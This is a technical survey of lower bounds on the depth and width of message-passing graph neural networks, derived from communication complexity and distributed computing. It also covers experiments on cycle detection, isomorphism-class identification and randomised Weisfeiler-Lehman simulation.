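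For longer even cycles, the upper and lower bounds still differ. Fraigniaud and colleagues gave a deterministic algorithm that takes O(n^(1−2/k)) rounds for cycles of even length k, which is O(n^(2/3)) for 6-cycles, while the lower bound is about √n. For odd cycles, an algorithm by Korhonen and Rybicki takes O(n) rounds, which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

*The Complexity of Distributed Minimum Weight Cycle Approximation* (2026) uses the same method, with two graphs joined by a matching, to bound how fast an algorithm can approximate the lightest cycle in a weighted graph. The number of bits the two halves can encode depends on a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many edges a graph can have without short cycles.

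### The diameter

A much smaller cut is possible for the diameter, the largest distance between two nodes. Abboud, Censor-Hillel and Khoury built a graph whose cut has only order log n edges (*Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Distributed Distance Computations, Even in Sparse Networks*, 2016). The version here follows the later journal paper by Abboud and colleagues, *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds*.

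Let the strings have m bits, where m is a power of two. Alice has one node per bit, a₀ to aₘ₋₁, and Bob has b₀ to bₘ₋₁. For each digit position in the binary form of the indices, each party adds two digit nodes, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Alice connects each aᵢ to her digit nodes that match i in binary, and Bob does the same for each bᵢ. For each position, edges across the cut connect Alice's 0-node to Bob's 1-node and her 1-node to his 0-node.

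If i ≠ j, their binary forms differ in some digit, so a three-step path connects aᵢ to bⱼ. For example, 5 is 101 in binary and 4 is 100. The path goes from a₅ to Alice's 1-node for the last digit, then to Bob's 0-node for that digit, then to b₄. No such path connects aᵢ to bᵢ, because all their digits agree.

Each party also adds two hubs. Alice's string hub has edges to all the aᵢ, her digit hub has edges to all her digit nodes, and an edge joins the two hubs. Bob does the same, and an edge joins his digit hub to Alice's. The route from aᵢ to bᵢ through all four hubs takes five steps, and no route through the digit nodes is shorter.

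Alice and Bob then add shortcuts based on their strings. If x has a 0 at position i, Alice joins aᵢ directly to her digit hub, and Bob does the same for bᵢ if y has a 0 there. One shortcut reduces the distance between aᵢ and bᵢ to 4. All other pairs of nodes are at most 4 steps apart, so the diameter is 5 if both strings have a 1 in the same position and at most 4 otherwise. Loukas's appendix reverses the condition here as well, adding shortcuts where the strings have 1s.

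The graph has 2m + 4 log₂ m + 4 nodes, and the cut has 2 log₂ m + 1 edges. Since m is proportional to n, the depth d is Ω(n/(w log² n)), so dw must be at least of order n/log² n.

For m = 2²⁰, the graph has about 2.1 million nodes and a cut of 41 edges. With width 10 and 22 bits for each coordinate and identifier, 19,844 bits cross the cut per layer, so the network needs at least 53 layers, even though no two nodes are more than five steps apart. The 6-cycle graph with N = 1,000 has nearly as many nodes and nearly the same string length, but its cut has 2,000 edges, so the bound is only two layers.

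An older graph by Silvio Frischknecht and co-authors encodes order n² bits with a cut of order n edges. It gives Ω(n/log n), the bound listed in Loukas's table, which is slightly higher than the newer graph's. But the older graph has order n² edges, while the newer one has only order n log n, and this matters for approximation. The proof replaces edges with paths of length P to make the two possible diameters differ by a large factor, and in a dense graph this adds so many nodes that the bound drops to about √n.

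Stretching the sparse graph weakens the bound by only a logarithmic factor. After some changes to the construction, the diameter is 6P + 1 if the strings share a 1 and 4P + 2 otherwise. For P = 10 that is 61 or 42, so any estimate within a factor of 1.45 is enough to tell whether the strings share a 1. As P grows, the ratio approaches 3/2, and Abboud and colleagues conclude that approximating the diameter within any fixed factor below 3/2 takes Ω(n/log³ n) rounds. Loukas lists a bound of only about √n for approximation within 3/2. Later work raised the bound for a factor of exactly 3/2 to nearly n as well.

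### Other tasks

Loukas applied the theorem to about a dozen problems. The table lists the main ones, with known upper bounds on the number of CONGEST rounds needed to solve them.

| Task | Loukas's bound | Rounds that suffice in CONGEST |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a cycle of fixed odd length k ≥ 5 | dw = Ω(n/log n) | O(n) |
| Detect a cycle of fixed even length k ≥ 4 | dw = Ω(√n/log n) | O(n^(1−2/k)) |
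| Compute the diameter | dw = Ω(n/log n) | order n/log n plus the diameter |
| Approximate the minimum spanning tree within a constant factor | d√w = Ω(√n/log n) | about √n plus the diameter |
| Find a minimum vertex cover | d = Ω(n²/log² n) for constant w | O(n²) |

A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all nodes. The same bound holds for approximating a shortest path or a minimum cut, and for checking whether a marked set of edges is connected or forms a spanning tree.

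The factor √w in these bounds comes from a different simulation, which Atish Das Sarma and co-authors developed. Their graph has many long parallel paths, and above them a shallow tree that links any two nodes in order log n steps. The string x affects only the left ends of the paths, and y only the right ends. A fixed border between Alice's and Bob's nodes would cut every path, so the set of nodes each party simulates changes from layer to layer. Alice starts by simulating everything except the right ends, and Bob everything except the left ends. After each layer, each party stops simulating the column of nodes closest to the other's end, because those nodes may now depend on the other's string. The parties therefore never have to exchange messages sent along the paths, only the messages of order log n tree nodes.

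The simulation works until no columns remain. With ℓ nodes per path, there are about n/ℓ paths, each encoding one bit, so the depth is at least on the order of min(ℓ, n/(ℓ · w log² n)). The best choice of ℓ makes the two terms equal, which gives a depth of Ω(√n/(√w · log n)).

A graph's degeneracy is the smallest number g such that every subgraph has a node with at most g neighbours within that subgraph. In *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition*, Blin, Couto and colleagues (2026) used the moving border to show that computing the degeneracy takes at least about √n rounds, and showed that the fixed-cut framework gives no useful bound for this problem. The best algorithm they describe takes up to order n rounds.

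A vertex cover is a set of nodes that touches every edge. The bound for finding a minimum vertex cover is high because the hard graph combines the advantages of the two diameter graphs, with order n² bits and a cut of order log n edges. The problem is NP-hard, but the bound holds even if each layer can solve NP-hard problems instantly. Finding a cover at most slightly more than twice the minimum size takes fewer than log n rounds.

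### The 4-cycle experiment

In 2019 Loukas also trained networks to detect 4-cycles, to test whether the product dw predicts success in practice. The graphs came from five distributions modelled on the lower-bound construction, with 8, 16, 24, 32 and 44 nodes. Each distribution had 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, half of them with a 4-cycle. The networks were graph isomorphism networks (GINs), a standard message-passing type, with skip connections around each layer. Loukas trained four networks for each combination of distribution, width (2, 10 or 20) and depth (5, 10, 15 or 20), for a total of 240.

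On graphs of up to 16 nodes, even small networks classified every test graph correctly. No network exceeded 95% accuracy on larger graphs, and none reached 80% on the largest. For the same product of depth and width, dw, accuracy fell as the graphs grew, although the cycles always had four nodes. Among comparable networks, success depended on dw and hardly at all on whether depth or width was larger. Loukas counted a network as successful if its test accuracy exceeded 95%, so this last finding seems to rest on the graphs with 8 and 16 nodes.

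The trend is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it. The quantity √n/log₂ n grows only from 0.9 for 8 nodes to 1.2 for 44, while dw ranged from 10 to 400 in these networks. The bound is far below dw for even the smallest network, so it can't explain why accuracy fell.

The experiment can't show that the bound is tight either. Loukas points out that a network that fails may only have got stuck in training, and that a better one of the same size may exist. The result would be decisive only if a network below the bound solved every hard instance, which would refute the theorem.

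Another part of the experiment suggests that learning was the obstacle. Networks solved the task when every graph had the same identifiers, but when Loukas reassigned the identifiers at random from graph to graph, networks fitted the training graphs and failed on new ones. The theorem applies equally well to both kinds of identifier, since each distinguishes all the nodes.

*Building powerful and equivariant graph neural networks with structural message-passing* (2020) reported later tests with more training data, 10,000 graphs per setting. On graphs of 36 nodes, GIN without identifiers detected 4-cycles with 93% accuracy. Pairs that no such network can tell apart, like the ring of eight and the two rings of four, must have been rare among these graphs, or other features must usually have indicated the answer.

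For 6-cycles on 56 nodes, GIN with random identifiers reached 81% accuracy with 1,000 training graphs and 96% with 5,000. Its depth and width stayed the same, so the additional data alone accounts for the improvement. The 2019 networks were each trained on 1,000 graphs, so too little data may also explain at least part of their drop on larger graphs.

The architecture introduced in the 2020 paper reached at least 99.9% in every setting. Each of its nodes stores a matrix with one row for every node in the graph, so its width grows in proportion to n, which is far more than the bound requires. It also learned from fewer examples, reaching 97.6% on the 6-cycle task after 1,000 training graphs. The paper attributes this to a design in which renumbering the nodes only rearranges the rows, so the network does not have to learn that the numbering is arbitrary.

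*Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) reported that random identifiers did not help in experiments on finding patterns in directed graphs, although in theory they let a network compute anything. The networks still needed extra inputs, such as a number for each of a node's edges, which they could in principle have derived from the identifiers.

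## Deciding which graph a network has been given

The 2019 bounds on depth times width concern single properties of a graph, such as whether it contains a 4-cycle, and show only that a network that is too small fails on some graph. Loukas (2020), in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, set a harder task. The network receives a graph with numbered nodes and must output its isomorphism class, the set of all graphs obtainable by renumbering its nodes. The resulting bounds hold for typical graphs as well as for the worst ones, but they are strong largely because the answer is long.

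### Communication capacity

Suppose Alice and Bob hold disjoint sets of nodes in the input graph. The communication capacity of a network on that graph is the largest number of symbols it can transmit between the two sets, summed over both directions and all layers. A symbol is the value of one coordinate, so a capacity of c symbols is cp bits at precision p.

Let layer ℓ have messages of m_ℓ coordinates, node states of w_ℓ coordinates and a global state of γ_ℓ coordinates. A global state is the state of an extra node that is joined to every other node. Loukas's bound is

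capacity ≤ |cut| · Σ min(m_ℓ, w_ℓ) + Σ γ_ℓ,

where both sums run over the layers, and a cut edge that carries messages both ways counts twice.

The proof treats the symbols as a flow from Alice's part to Bob's. Every ordinary route between the parts passes through a node, which can carry at most w_ℓ symbols, and a cut edge, which can carry at most m_ℓ. The smaller number is the limit, because a message can't carry more information than the state it is computed from. All other routes pass through the global node, which can carry γ_ℓ symbols. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity that separates the two sides, which gives the formula.

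If one edge joins the two halves of a graph, messages have 64 coordinates of 16 bits each, and node states are wider than messages, the edge carries 2 · 64 · 16 = 2,048 bits per layer. By the formula, a global state of 256 coordinates adds 4,096 bits, which triples the total. If 100 edges joined the halves, they would carry 204,800 bits, and the same global state would add only 2%. A global state therefore matters most when few edges join the halves, which is also when the bounds are strongest.

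The formula needs the same caution with a global node as with a final pooling step. If the global node only adds up its messages, the partial sums take about 256 coordinates each way, so a safe count is 8,192 bits instead of 4,096. If the node can apply any function to its messages, the formula fails. Suppose each half has 1,000 nodes, and they all send their lists of neighbours to the global node in the second layer. The global node then stores a single bit recording whether the halves are identical. With 2,000-bit messages, the formula gives a capacity of at most 8,002 bits over the two layers, but a deterministic protocol needs 499,500 bits to compare the halves. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?* (2020), one referee objected that the definition of capacity was not rigorous, and the global node is a case where this matters.

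*Escaping Oversquashing* (Marcoccia, 2026) bounds how much a global node must store in a simpler task. Each of n source nodes holds a label, a permutation assigns the labels to n target nodes, and each target must output the label assigned to it. A deterministic network that solves all n! cases needs at least log₂(n!) bits in the states that carry this information. For 100 sources, that is 525 bits, or 33 coordinates at 16 bits each. A network with a global state of any size fails if that state only adds the same term to every target's output, because swapping two targets' labels requires changing their outputs differently. In Marcoccia's experiments, memories with rows that targets could select separately solved the test tasks, while ordinary global nodes of similar or larger size reached about 10.6% accuracy.

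### Counting the possible answers

Loukas's hard family contains graphs on n = 2v nodes that split into three pieces:

- Alice's subgraph, on nodes 1 to v.
- Bob's subgraph, on nodes v + 1 to 2v.
- A thin connection between them, which both parties know. One edge is enough.

For the main bound, each subgraph can be any connected graph on v nodes. There are 2^(v(v−1)/2) numbered graphs on v nodes, and nearly all of them are connected when v is large. Renumbering a graph's nodes gives at most v! numbered graphs, so the number of classes c(v) is at least about 2^(v(v−1)/2)/v!. For v = 6 there are 26,704 connected numbered graphs and 720 renumberings, which gives at least 38 classes. The true number is higher, at 112, because symmetric graphs have fewer distinct renumberings.

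The class of the whole graph determines the classes of both halves but not which half is Alice's, so there are at least c(v)(c(v) + 1)/2 possible answers. Each leaf of a protocol tree carries one answer, and a protocol that exchanges b bits has at most 2^b leaves. Hence b is at least 2 log₂ c(v) − 1, or roughly v² − 2v log₂ v. Sending one bit for each possible edge takes v(v − 1) bits, so the bound is nearly tight.

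Loukas uses Richard Otter's 1948 result that the number of isomorphism classes of trees on v nodes grows like 2.956^v, up to a factor polynomial in v. Specifying the classes of two trees therefore takes about 3.1v bits.

The capacity bound that these numbers give for a network depends on its readout, the step that turns the final node states into an output. In a consensus readout, nearly every node's final state must reveal the class, so both parties learn it. In what Loukas calls majority voting, a fixed number of nodes is enough, so only one party may learn it, and the bound is about half as large. With v = n/2, both readouts require a capacity of Ω(n²) for connected graphs and Ω(n) for trees.

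If each half of the graph has 1,000 nodes, the halves must exchange about 982,000 bits under consensus. At the 2,048 bits per layer computed above, this takes at least 480 layers. A global state lowers the minimum to 160 layers by Loukas's formula, or to 96 if the partial sums are counted in both directions. Trees of the same size require about 3,070 bits, or at least two layers.

Loukas's blog post *How hard is to distinguish graphs with GNNs* (2020) compares these results with a simpler argument. Information travels only one step per layer, so the depth must be at least the graph's diameter. That gives a depth of order n for connected graphs in the worst case and order √n for an average tree. The capacity bound is stronger for narrow networks, but the diameter argument gives the larger depth bound once the width exceeds about n for general graphs or √n for average trees. With a global state,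 any two nodes are at most two steps apart, so the diameter argument gives almost no bound and the capacity bound is more useful.

The bounds apply with or without node identifiers. Without identifiers, no network of any size can recognize every connected graph, but networks can still recognize trees. They can carry out the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours, and this test tells all trees apart. The tree bound is therefore the informative one for those networks.

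### Random graphs and random trees

Few reductions give an average-case bound. The inner product reduction for ReLU networks does, but only because of a special identity. An average-case bound is easier to get for naming a graph, because a random graph usually has a name that only a small fraction of graphs share.

Loukas defines the expected communication complexity as the smallest average number of symbols that a correct protocol can exchange when the input is random. The bits along the path to each leaf of the protocol tree form a codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the average codeword length is at least the entropy of the leaf, which is at least the entropy of the class because the leaf determines the class.

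Suppose each possible edge within a half is present with probability q, independently of the others. The two halves then have an entropy of v(v − 1)H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Ignoring the vertex numbering removes at most log₂(2(v!)²) bits, so about v²H(q) remain. The average-case bound equals the worst-case bound at q = 1/2 and is slightly less than half as large at q = 0.1. If only one party has to learn the class, Loukas's proof gives a quadratic bound only for q between about 0.11 and 0.89. For trees drawn uniformly from all classes, the average-case and worst-case bounds agree.

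The expected version also covers networks whose depth or width varies with the input. Their average capacity must reach the expected complexity.

Loukas bounds how often a small network fails by taking the best protocol that never errs and letting r be the ratio of its longest run to its average one. A network with less than a fraction δ of the expected complexity then errs with probability at least (1 − δ)/(r − δ), which is 71% for r = 1.2 and δ = 1/2. The proof has a gap because the bound is on how often the errorless protocol runs long, but a small network need not fail on exactly those inputs.

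Counting the protocol's leaves closes the gap and gives a stronger result. A protocol of b bits has at most 2^b leaves, so it can be correct on at most 2^b classes. At q = 1/2, no class with connected halves has a probability above 2(v!)²/2^(v(v−1)), so each missing bit halves the maximum chance of success. Apart from the very rare graphs with a disconnected half, a network that is 20 bits short correctly identifies fewer than one random graph in a million.

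### How much of the bound is the answer's length

The proof of the lower bound uses only the number of possible answers and the fact that each party starts with half of the graph. A simple protocol almost matches the bound by having each party send the name of its half's class and at most log₂ v further bits to show where the connecting edge attaches. A second referee in the NeurIPS reviews asked whether the length of a graph's description would give the bound without communication complexity. The referee was largely right, although the proof does need to count the leaves of the protocol tree because messages travel both ways.

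The length of the answer also sets a minimum state size, regardless of depth. Under either readout, a single node's final state must reveal the class, so the state needs at least as many bits as the name of the class, about n²/4 in the hard family. If messages are as wide as states, a network that meets this requirement satisfies the capacity bound with one layer. The capacity bound adds a further constraint only when messages are much narrower than states, as in the 480-layer example.

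Counting the possible answers to a yes-or-no question gives a bound of only one bit, so a larger bound has to come from a different communication problem. *Distributed Testing of Graph Isomorphism in the CONGEST model* (Levi and Medina, 2020) uses the equality problem for the case where one machine is given a known graph and the machines must decide whether their own network is isomorphic to it.

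In the hard family of graphs, each party has two rows of k nodes, and the party's string of k² bits (x for Alice, y for Bob) determines which edges join one row to the other. Each row is also a path with an extra node attached to its first node, so the shape alone determines the numbering. Each party has a hub, and a single edge joins the two hubs. Alice's hub has two dangling nodes and Bob's has three, so the two halves can be told apart. Two such graphs are therefore isomorphic only if they have the same string for Alice's half and the same string for Bob's half. Alice builds the known graph by using x for both halves, so the answer is yes exactly when x = y.

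A deterministic algorithm therefore needs Ω(n²/log n) rounds. For k = 500, the graph has 2,015 nodes and the strings have 250,000 bits, so a network that sends 2,048 bits per layer across the edge needs at least 123 layers. Identifying the class of a graph of almost the same size took 480 layers.

Randomness removes most of this bound but barely lowers the bound for naming a class. Levi and Medina give a randomised algorithm that takes O(n) rounds. It treats the network's table of edges as one huge number and computes its remainders modulo order n random primes. The machine with the known graph then compares those remainders with the ones for each of the n! renumberings of that graph. One prime is enough for the identical subgraph problem of Abboud and colleagues, which fixes the numbering in advance. For naming a uniformly random class, allowing a randomised protocol that succeeds with probability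 2/3 lowers the bound by less than one bit, because a b-bit protocol can be right on at most 2^b classes for each outcome of its coins.

### The 420 networks

Loukas also trained networks to identify a graph's class, using four sets of connected graphs with 6 to 12 nodes and eight sets of trees with 8 to 22 nodes. Each graph had two halves joined by one edge, and each node received its number as input, with the numbers shuffled within each half. The datasets had 10,000 to 100,000 graphs, with 5% held out for testing. For each of the 12 tasks, Loukas trained graph isomorphism networks with every combination of seven depths (2 to 8) and five widths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). The networks' messages were as wide as their states, and they had no global state.

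| Nodes | Classes | Bits to name a class | Smallest capacity that reached 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 8 | 21 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 231 | 7.9 | 24 |
| 12 | 6,328 | 12.6 | 112 |

Accuracy rose with capacity on both graphs and trees. Depth and width were largely interchangeable, as long as the network was deep enough for each node to receive information from the whole graph. Networks with a capacity below the theoretical bound did almost as poorly on the training data as on the test data, so they weren't just failing to generalise. Loukas concludes that they lacked the expressive power for the task, but difficulty in training very narrow networks would produce the same pattern.

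The match with theory depends on counting each coordinate as one bit, on the grounds that a neuron is either active or not, but the coordinates were real numbers. At 16 bits each, even the smallest network, with one coordinate and two layers, could send 32 bits in each direction. That is more than any of the 12 tasks requires, so the theorem rules out none of the 420 networks. Larger networks did better in the experiment, and larger graphs needed larger networks. From 6 to 12 nodes, the capacity networks needed grew 28-fold, while the number of bits required by the bound grew only eightfold.

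A larger network, with depth 10 and width 32, reached 100% test accuracy on nine of the tasks and 99.96% on the 12-node graphs. On 22-node trees it fitted the training data perfectly but scored 82.9% on the test set. Loukas expected more data to help.

Loukas infers that networks of practical size should handle graphs of at most a few dozen nodes. The theorem alone doesn't support that limit, because identifying a 36-node graph from the hard family takes about 200 bits, which fit into 13 coordinates of 16 bits each.

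## How randomness and knowledge of the input weaken the equality bound

In one step of the Weisfeiler-Lehman (WL) test, two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they have the same old colour and the same multiset of neighbours' colours. Cui and colleagues proved by a reduction from equality that a message-passing network needs depth d = Ω(D + m/(wp)) to carry out this step on every graph, where D is the diameter, m the number of edges and wp the bandwidth. In their hard family, x and y have order m bits each, x sets the edges in Alice's half of the graph, y sets those in Bob's half, and the cut is a single edge. After three steps of the test, a certain node in Alice's half has the same colour as a certain node in Bob's half exactly when x = y, so a network that carries out each step correctly also decides equality. The bound assumes that the network never errs and that its parameters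 don't depend on the graph. If either assumption fails, a single layer with short messages can be enough.

A node's type is its old colour together with the multiset of its neighbours' colours. The node computes its type in one layer and must then assign that type a colour. There are far more possible types than colours, so a network that must never give two types the same colour needs information about which types occur elsewhere in the graph. A random hash function removes this need. Every node applies the same function to its type, so equal types always get the same colour and different types rarely do. The randomised protocol for equality works for the same reason.

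### Hashing the neighbours' colours

Two constructions from 2019 showed that networks can simulate the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, but both used messages of order n bits. The one by Keyulu Xu and co-authors could also need exponentially large networks inside each node, and the one by Christopher Morris and co-authors needed different weights for each graph. *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced the messages to O(log n) bits and the networks to a size polylogarithmic in n, with weights drawn from one distribution that works for every graph. Its construction counts each node among its own neighbours, which does not change the partition for any colouring that the test can produce.

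Their simpler construction uses a prime F larger than 2n and numbers the colours from 0 to F − 1. Each node sends its colour as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the colour's position and 0 everywhere else. A node adds up the vectors it receives to count how many of its neighbours have each colour. The network also holds one random number between 0 and F − 1 for each colour. To get the node's new colour, it multiplies each count by that colour's number, adds the products and takes the remainder modulo F.

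Suppose F is 11, one node receives the colours 3, 3, 7 and another receives 3, 7, 7. If the random numbers for colours 3 and 7 are 4 and 9, the totals are 17 and 22, and the new colours are 6 and 0 modulo 11. The nodes get the same new colour only if the two random numbers are equal, which has probability 1/11.

The general proof is similar. Two different multisets contain some colour a different number of times, and the difference is smaller than F. Once the random numbers of all other colours are fixed, exactly one value of the remaining number makes the two results equal, so the collision probability is of order 1/F. If F is a large enough polynomial in n, probably no two nodes collide.

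This network is still large. It computes the remainder with only O(log n) ReLU units, but it needs order F units to turn the result back into a one-hot vector, and its messages have F coordinates.

The smaller construction replaces the one-hot vector with a short code. Suppose all nodes share a random string of F bits. A node with colour c sends the bit in position c, and each node sums the bits it receives. If two nodes see different multisets, their sums differ with probability at least 1/2. With order log n independent strings, the codes have order log n bits, and the probability that two such nodes agree on every sum is polynomially small. Each node then hashes its vector of sums to a number modulo F, as before, and looks up the code of that number for the next step.

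Storing these strings would again take order F parameters, so Aamand and colleagues generate them from short seeds. A random string has small bias if, for every non-empty set of positions, the parity of the bits in those positions is almost a fair coin flip. Cui and colleagues describe one such generator in their own proof:

1. Pick two random elements x and y of the finite field with 2^b elements, and write field elements as strings of b bits.
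2. Let bit i of the output be the inner product modulo 2 of x^(i−1) and y.

The parity of any set of output bits is the inner product of a polynomial in x with y. Because y is random, this parity is a fair coin flip unless the polynomial is zero at x. A polynomial of degree below F has fewer than F roots, so the bias is less than F/2^b. About 2 log F random bits, plus a few more to make the bias small, can therefore replace F random bits. Aamand and colleagues use a version in which a small threshold circuit computes any single bit as needed, so the network never has to store the string.

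The string used for the sums only needs small bias. The difference between two nodes' sums is an integer linear combination of the string's bits, and after dividing out any common factors of 2, at least one coefficient is odd. The difference can be zero only if the bits with odd coefficients have even parity, which has probability at most 1/2 + ε/2 for bias ε.

The resulting network has depth O(log n) inside each node and a number of ReLU units polylogarithmic in n. To run T steps of the test with total failure probability δ, it is enough that each pair of nodes collides with probability at most δ/(n²T) per step. The code length grows with log(n²T/δ), so even a long run adds few bits.

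Aamand and colleagues also simulated their construction in 2022, computing the colours directly without building or training a network and using fully random strings instead of the generator. On random graphs in which nodes had about 20 neighbours, messages of about 3 log n bits were enough for at least 70% of runs to match the exact test at every step. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, all 30 runs matched at 35 bits. The exact test stopped changing after at most five steps on all of these graphs, so the simulations don't cover the long runs that some graphs need.

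### Lower bounds that survive randomness

Messages of order log n bits are also necessary, even if the nodes share unlimited random bits and may err. Aamand and colleagues prove this on a graph made of separate pieces, with two copies of each. Piece k has a top node joined to a middle node, which is joined to k bottom nodes. After two steps of the test, two top nodes must have the same colour if their pieces have the same k, and different colours otherwise.

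A top node receives information about k only through its edge to the middle node. Suppose b bits cross this edge. The proof fixes the shared random string at a value for which the network succeeds with probability at least 3/4. The two copies of a top node must usually agree, even though any remaining randomness in them is independent, so for each piece the top node gives one particular output at least 3/4 of the time. Some b-bit message must then lead to that output at least 3/4 of the time. Different pieces have different usual outputs, so they need different messages, and 2^b is at least the number of pieces.

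With m pieces, each doubled, the graph has m² + 5m nodes. A graph of 1,000 nodes fits 29 pieces, which need messages of at least 5 bits, and a graph of a million nodes fits 997, which need at least 10. Randomness doesn't remove this bound because the proof counts possible answers, as does the proof of the bound for naming a graph's isomorphism class. The equality bound disappears with randomness because a random hash can compare two long strings without distinguishing all possible strings.

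Aamand and colleagues also bound the number of ReLU units, using geometry instead of communication complexity. Each node holds a vector of integers below F, applies the same network φ to it, and adds up the results in its neighbourhood. The hard graph consists of pairs of three-node paths. In each pair, the end nodes of one path hold vectors whose first entries are 3a and 3a + 2 for a random a, while the end nodes of the other both hold vectors whose first entry is 3a + 1. All other entries agree.

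If φ is linear between 3a and 3a + 2, both paths give the same total, so their middle nodes become indistinguishable even though their neighbourhoods differ. A ReLU network with H units divides its input space into at most 2^H convex regions and is linear on each. For any fixed choice of the other entries, a region's boundary cuts at most two of the roughly F/3 possible intervals, so a random interval probably lies within one region if 2^H is well below F. When n is large, a network with at most log₂ F − 4 units almost certainly fails on some pair of paths, so F = 1,024 requires at least seven units.

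A node can have n − 1 neighbours, so F may be as large as n, and the bound is then of order log n. The construction uses a higher power of log n, and Aamand and colleagues left that gap open in 2022. Their proof also uses adversarially chosen vectors for a single step, and it doesn't establish that such vectors arise when the test starts from a real graph.

### One layer and 150 million colours

The constructions of Aamand and colleagues need a number of colours polynomial in n, with an exponent that depends on the failure probability and is hard to calculate. Cui and colleagues give an explicit number. With at least 3n²/(2p_f) colours, where p_f is the permitted failure probability, one layer is enough, with messages just long enough to hold a colour.

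Each node sends its colour, collects its neighbours' colours and writes its type as one long bit string, with the neighbours' colours in sorted order. It then hashes this string to one of F = 3n²/(2p_f) colours. Any two different types collide with probability at most 3/F. There are at most n²/2 pairs of nodes, so the probability of at least one collision is at most 3n²/(2F) = p_f.

For 1,000 nodes and p_f = 0.01, this takes 3 · 1,000²/0.02 = 150 million colours, or 28 bits per message. Running 1,000 steps with the same total failure probability would take 1,000 times as many colours, or 38 bits per message.

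A network that never errs needs more layers, and the gap grows quickly with the size of the graph. The deterministic bound has a sizeable constant factor, because the graph that encodes equality needs many extra nodes to give its other nodes the right degrees. With as few extra nodes as the proof allows, strings of s² bits fit into 30s + 9 nodes, so a graph of 999 nodes holds strings of 33² = 1,089 bits. Alice and Bob run the network three times, because the strings take three steps to affect the colours that they compare. With 28-bit messages they exchange 3 · 2 · 28 = 168 bits for each layer, plus 28 bits to compare two colours. Equality requires 1,089 bits of communication, so the network needs at least seven layers.

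The table repeats this calculation for larger graphs, always with p_f = 0.01 for the randomised network and the same message length for both networks.

| Nodes | Colours | Bits per message | Layers with 1% failure | Layers with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 28 | 1 | at least 7 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 34 | 1 | at least 544 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 41 | 1 | at least 45,158 |

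The 1% chance of error applies to each graph separately, so the random weights must be independent of the graph. Cui and colleagues contrast this with a stronger guarantee, that a single draw of the weights has a 99% chance of being right on all graphs at once. At least one draw would then be right on every graph, so the bounds in the last column would apply. Those bounds also imply that a one-layer network whose weights have been drawn and frozen fails on some graph of 100,000 nodes.

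The shallow network relies partly on more computation inside each node. Cui and colleagues let each node sort and hash a string of up to n colours in one operation, while Aamand and colleagues build their hash from ReLU units. With these more powerful nodes, Cui and colleagues use only order log n random bits when the number of colours is polynomial in n, compared with order log² n for the earlier construction.

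### How many random bits

Equality still gives a lower bound on the number of random bits a network needs. Cui and colleagues show that a network whose total communication dwp is O(log C), where C is the number of colours, needs Ω(log(n/(p_f log C))) random bits. For polynomially many colours above the threshold, their construction uses this many random bits up to a constant factor.

The proof uses a bound on equality protocols with limited shared randomness, which Ran Canetti and Oded Goldreich proved in 1993. Suppose a protocol exchanges k bits, uses R random bits and errs with probability at most ε. On any input, at most ε2^R of the 2^R possible seeds lead to a wrong answer. Alice and Bob can therefore run the protocol on 2ε2^R + 1 different seeds and take the majority answer, which is always right. This deterministic protocol exchanges k(2ε2^R + 1) bits, which must be at least the length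 of the strings, so 2^R must be large if k is small.

In *Communication Complexity of Equality and Error-Correcting Codes*, Jacobs, Jeang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar bound by turning a protocol into an error-correcting code. They encode each string x as the list of transcripts the protocol produces on (x, x), one for each seed. The lists for two different strings agree in only a small fraction of places, because any seed that gives both the same transcript leads to an error. Known limits on how many codewords can be this far apart then give the bound.

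For 1,000 nodes, the bound is weak in practice. Six random bits give 64 seeds, so failing on even one seed means a failure probability of 1/64, which is more than 1%. A network with six random bits and a failure probability of at most 1% must therefore be right for every seed, and it needs at least seven layers. A one-layer network needs at least seven random bits. The construction of Cui and colleagues uses about 150, far fewer than the 784,000 that a fully random linear hash would take.

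Aamand and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting. Each hash function sorts multisets of colours into F classes, so for any j functions, at least a 1/F^j fraction of all multisets fall in the same class under all j. There are exponentially many multisets, so a family that distinguishes every pair contains at least order n/log n functions. Choosing one of them takes order log n random bits. This argument doesn't limit the length of the messages.

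### When colours are scarce

There can be as many as n types in a graph, so a network needs at least n colours, and 150 million is far more than 1,000. With fewer than 3n²/(2p_f) colours, Cui and colleagues add a stage that ranks the hash values. Their network builds a tree from a marked root node, sends all hash values up the tree, sorts them at the root and sends the ranks back down. Each node uses the rank of its hash value as its new colour. This takes depth

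d = O(D + (log C + n log(n/p_f))/(wp)).

With this method, a network that never errs has to send whole types to the root, while the randomised network sends one short hash value for each node, or 28,000 bits for 1,000 nodes. The construction assumes that nodes can tell their edges apart and keep a separate state for each, which ordinary message-passing networks can't do.

To prove that having few colours is a real limitation, Cui and colleagues need a communication problem that stays hard for randomised protocols. Equality is too easy for these protocols, so they use the exists-equal problem. Alice and Bob each hold a list of n items and must decide whether the lists match in at least one position.

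In the graph, each party has a hub joined to n item nodes, and a path of about D edges joins the two hubs. Each item node has two other neighbours. Each party attaches extra nodes to these neighbours to set their degrees, which determine their colours after one step, and the two colours encode the item. After two steps, Alice's item node i and Bob's item node i have the same colour exactly when their items are equal. Item nodes in different positions never have the same colour.

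Alice and Bob run the network twice to simulate the two steps. Alice then sends Bob one bit for each of the C colours, marking the colours of her item nodes, and Bob checks whether any of his item nodes has one of those colours. When C is of order n, the whole protocol exchanges O(dwp + n) bits in O(d) rounds. With n² colours, Alice's last message alone would be too long for the protocol to give a bound.

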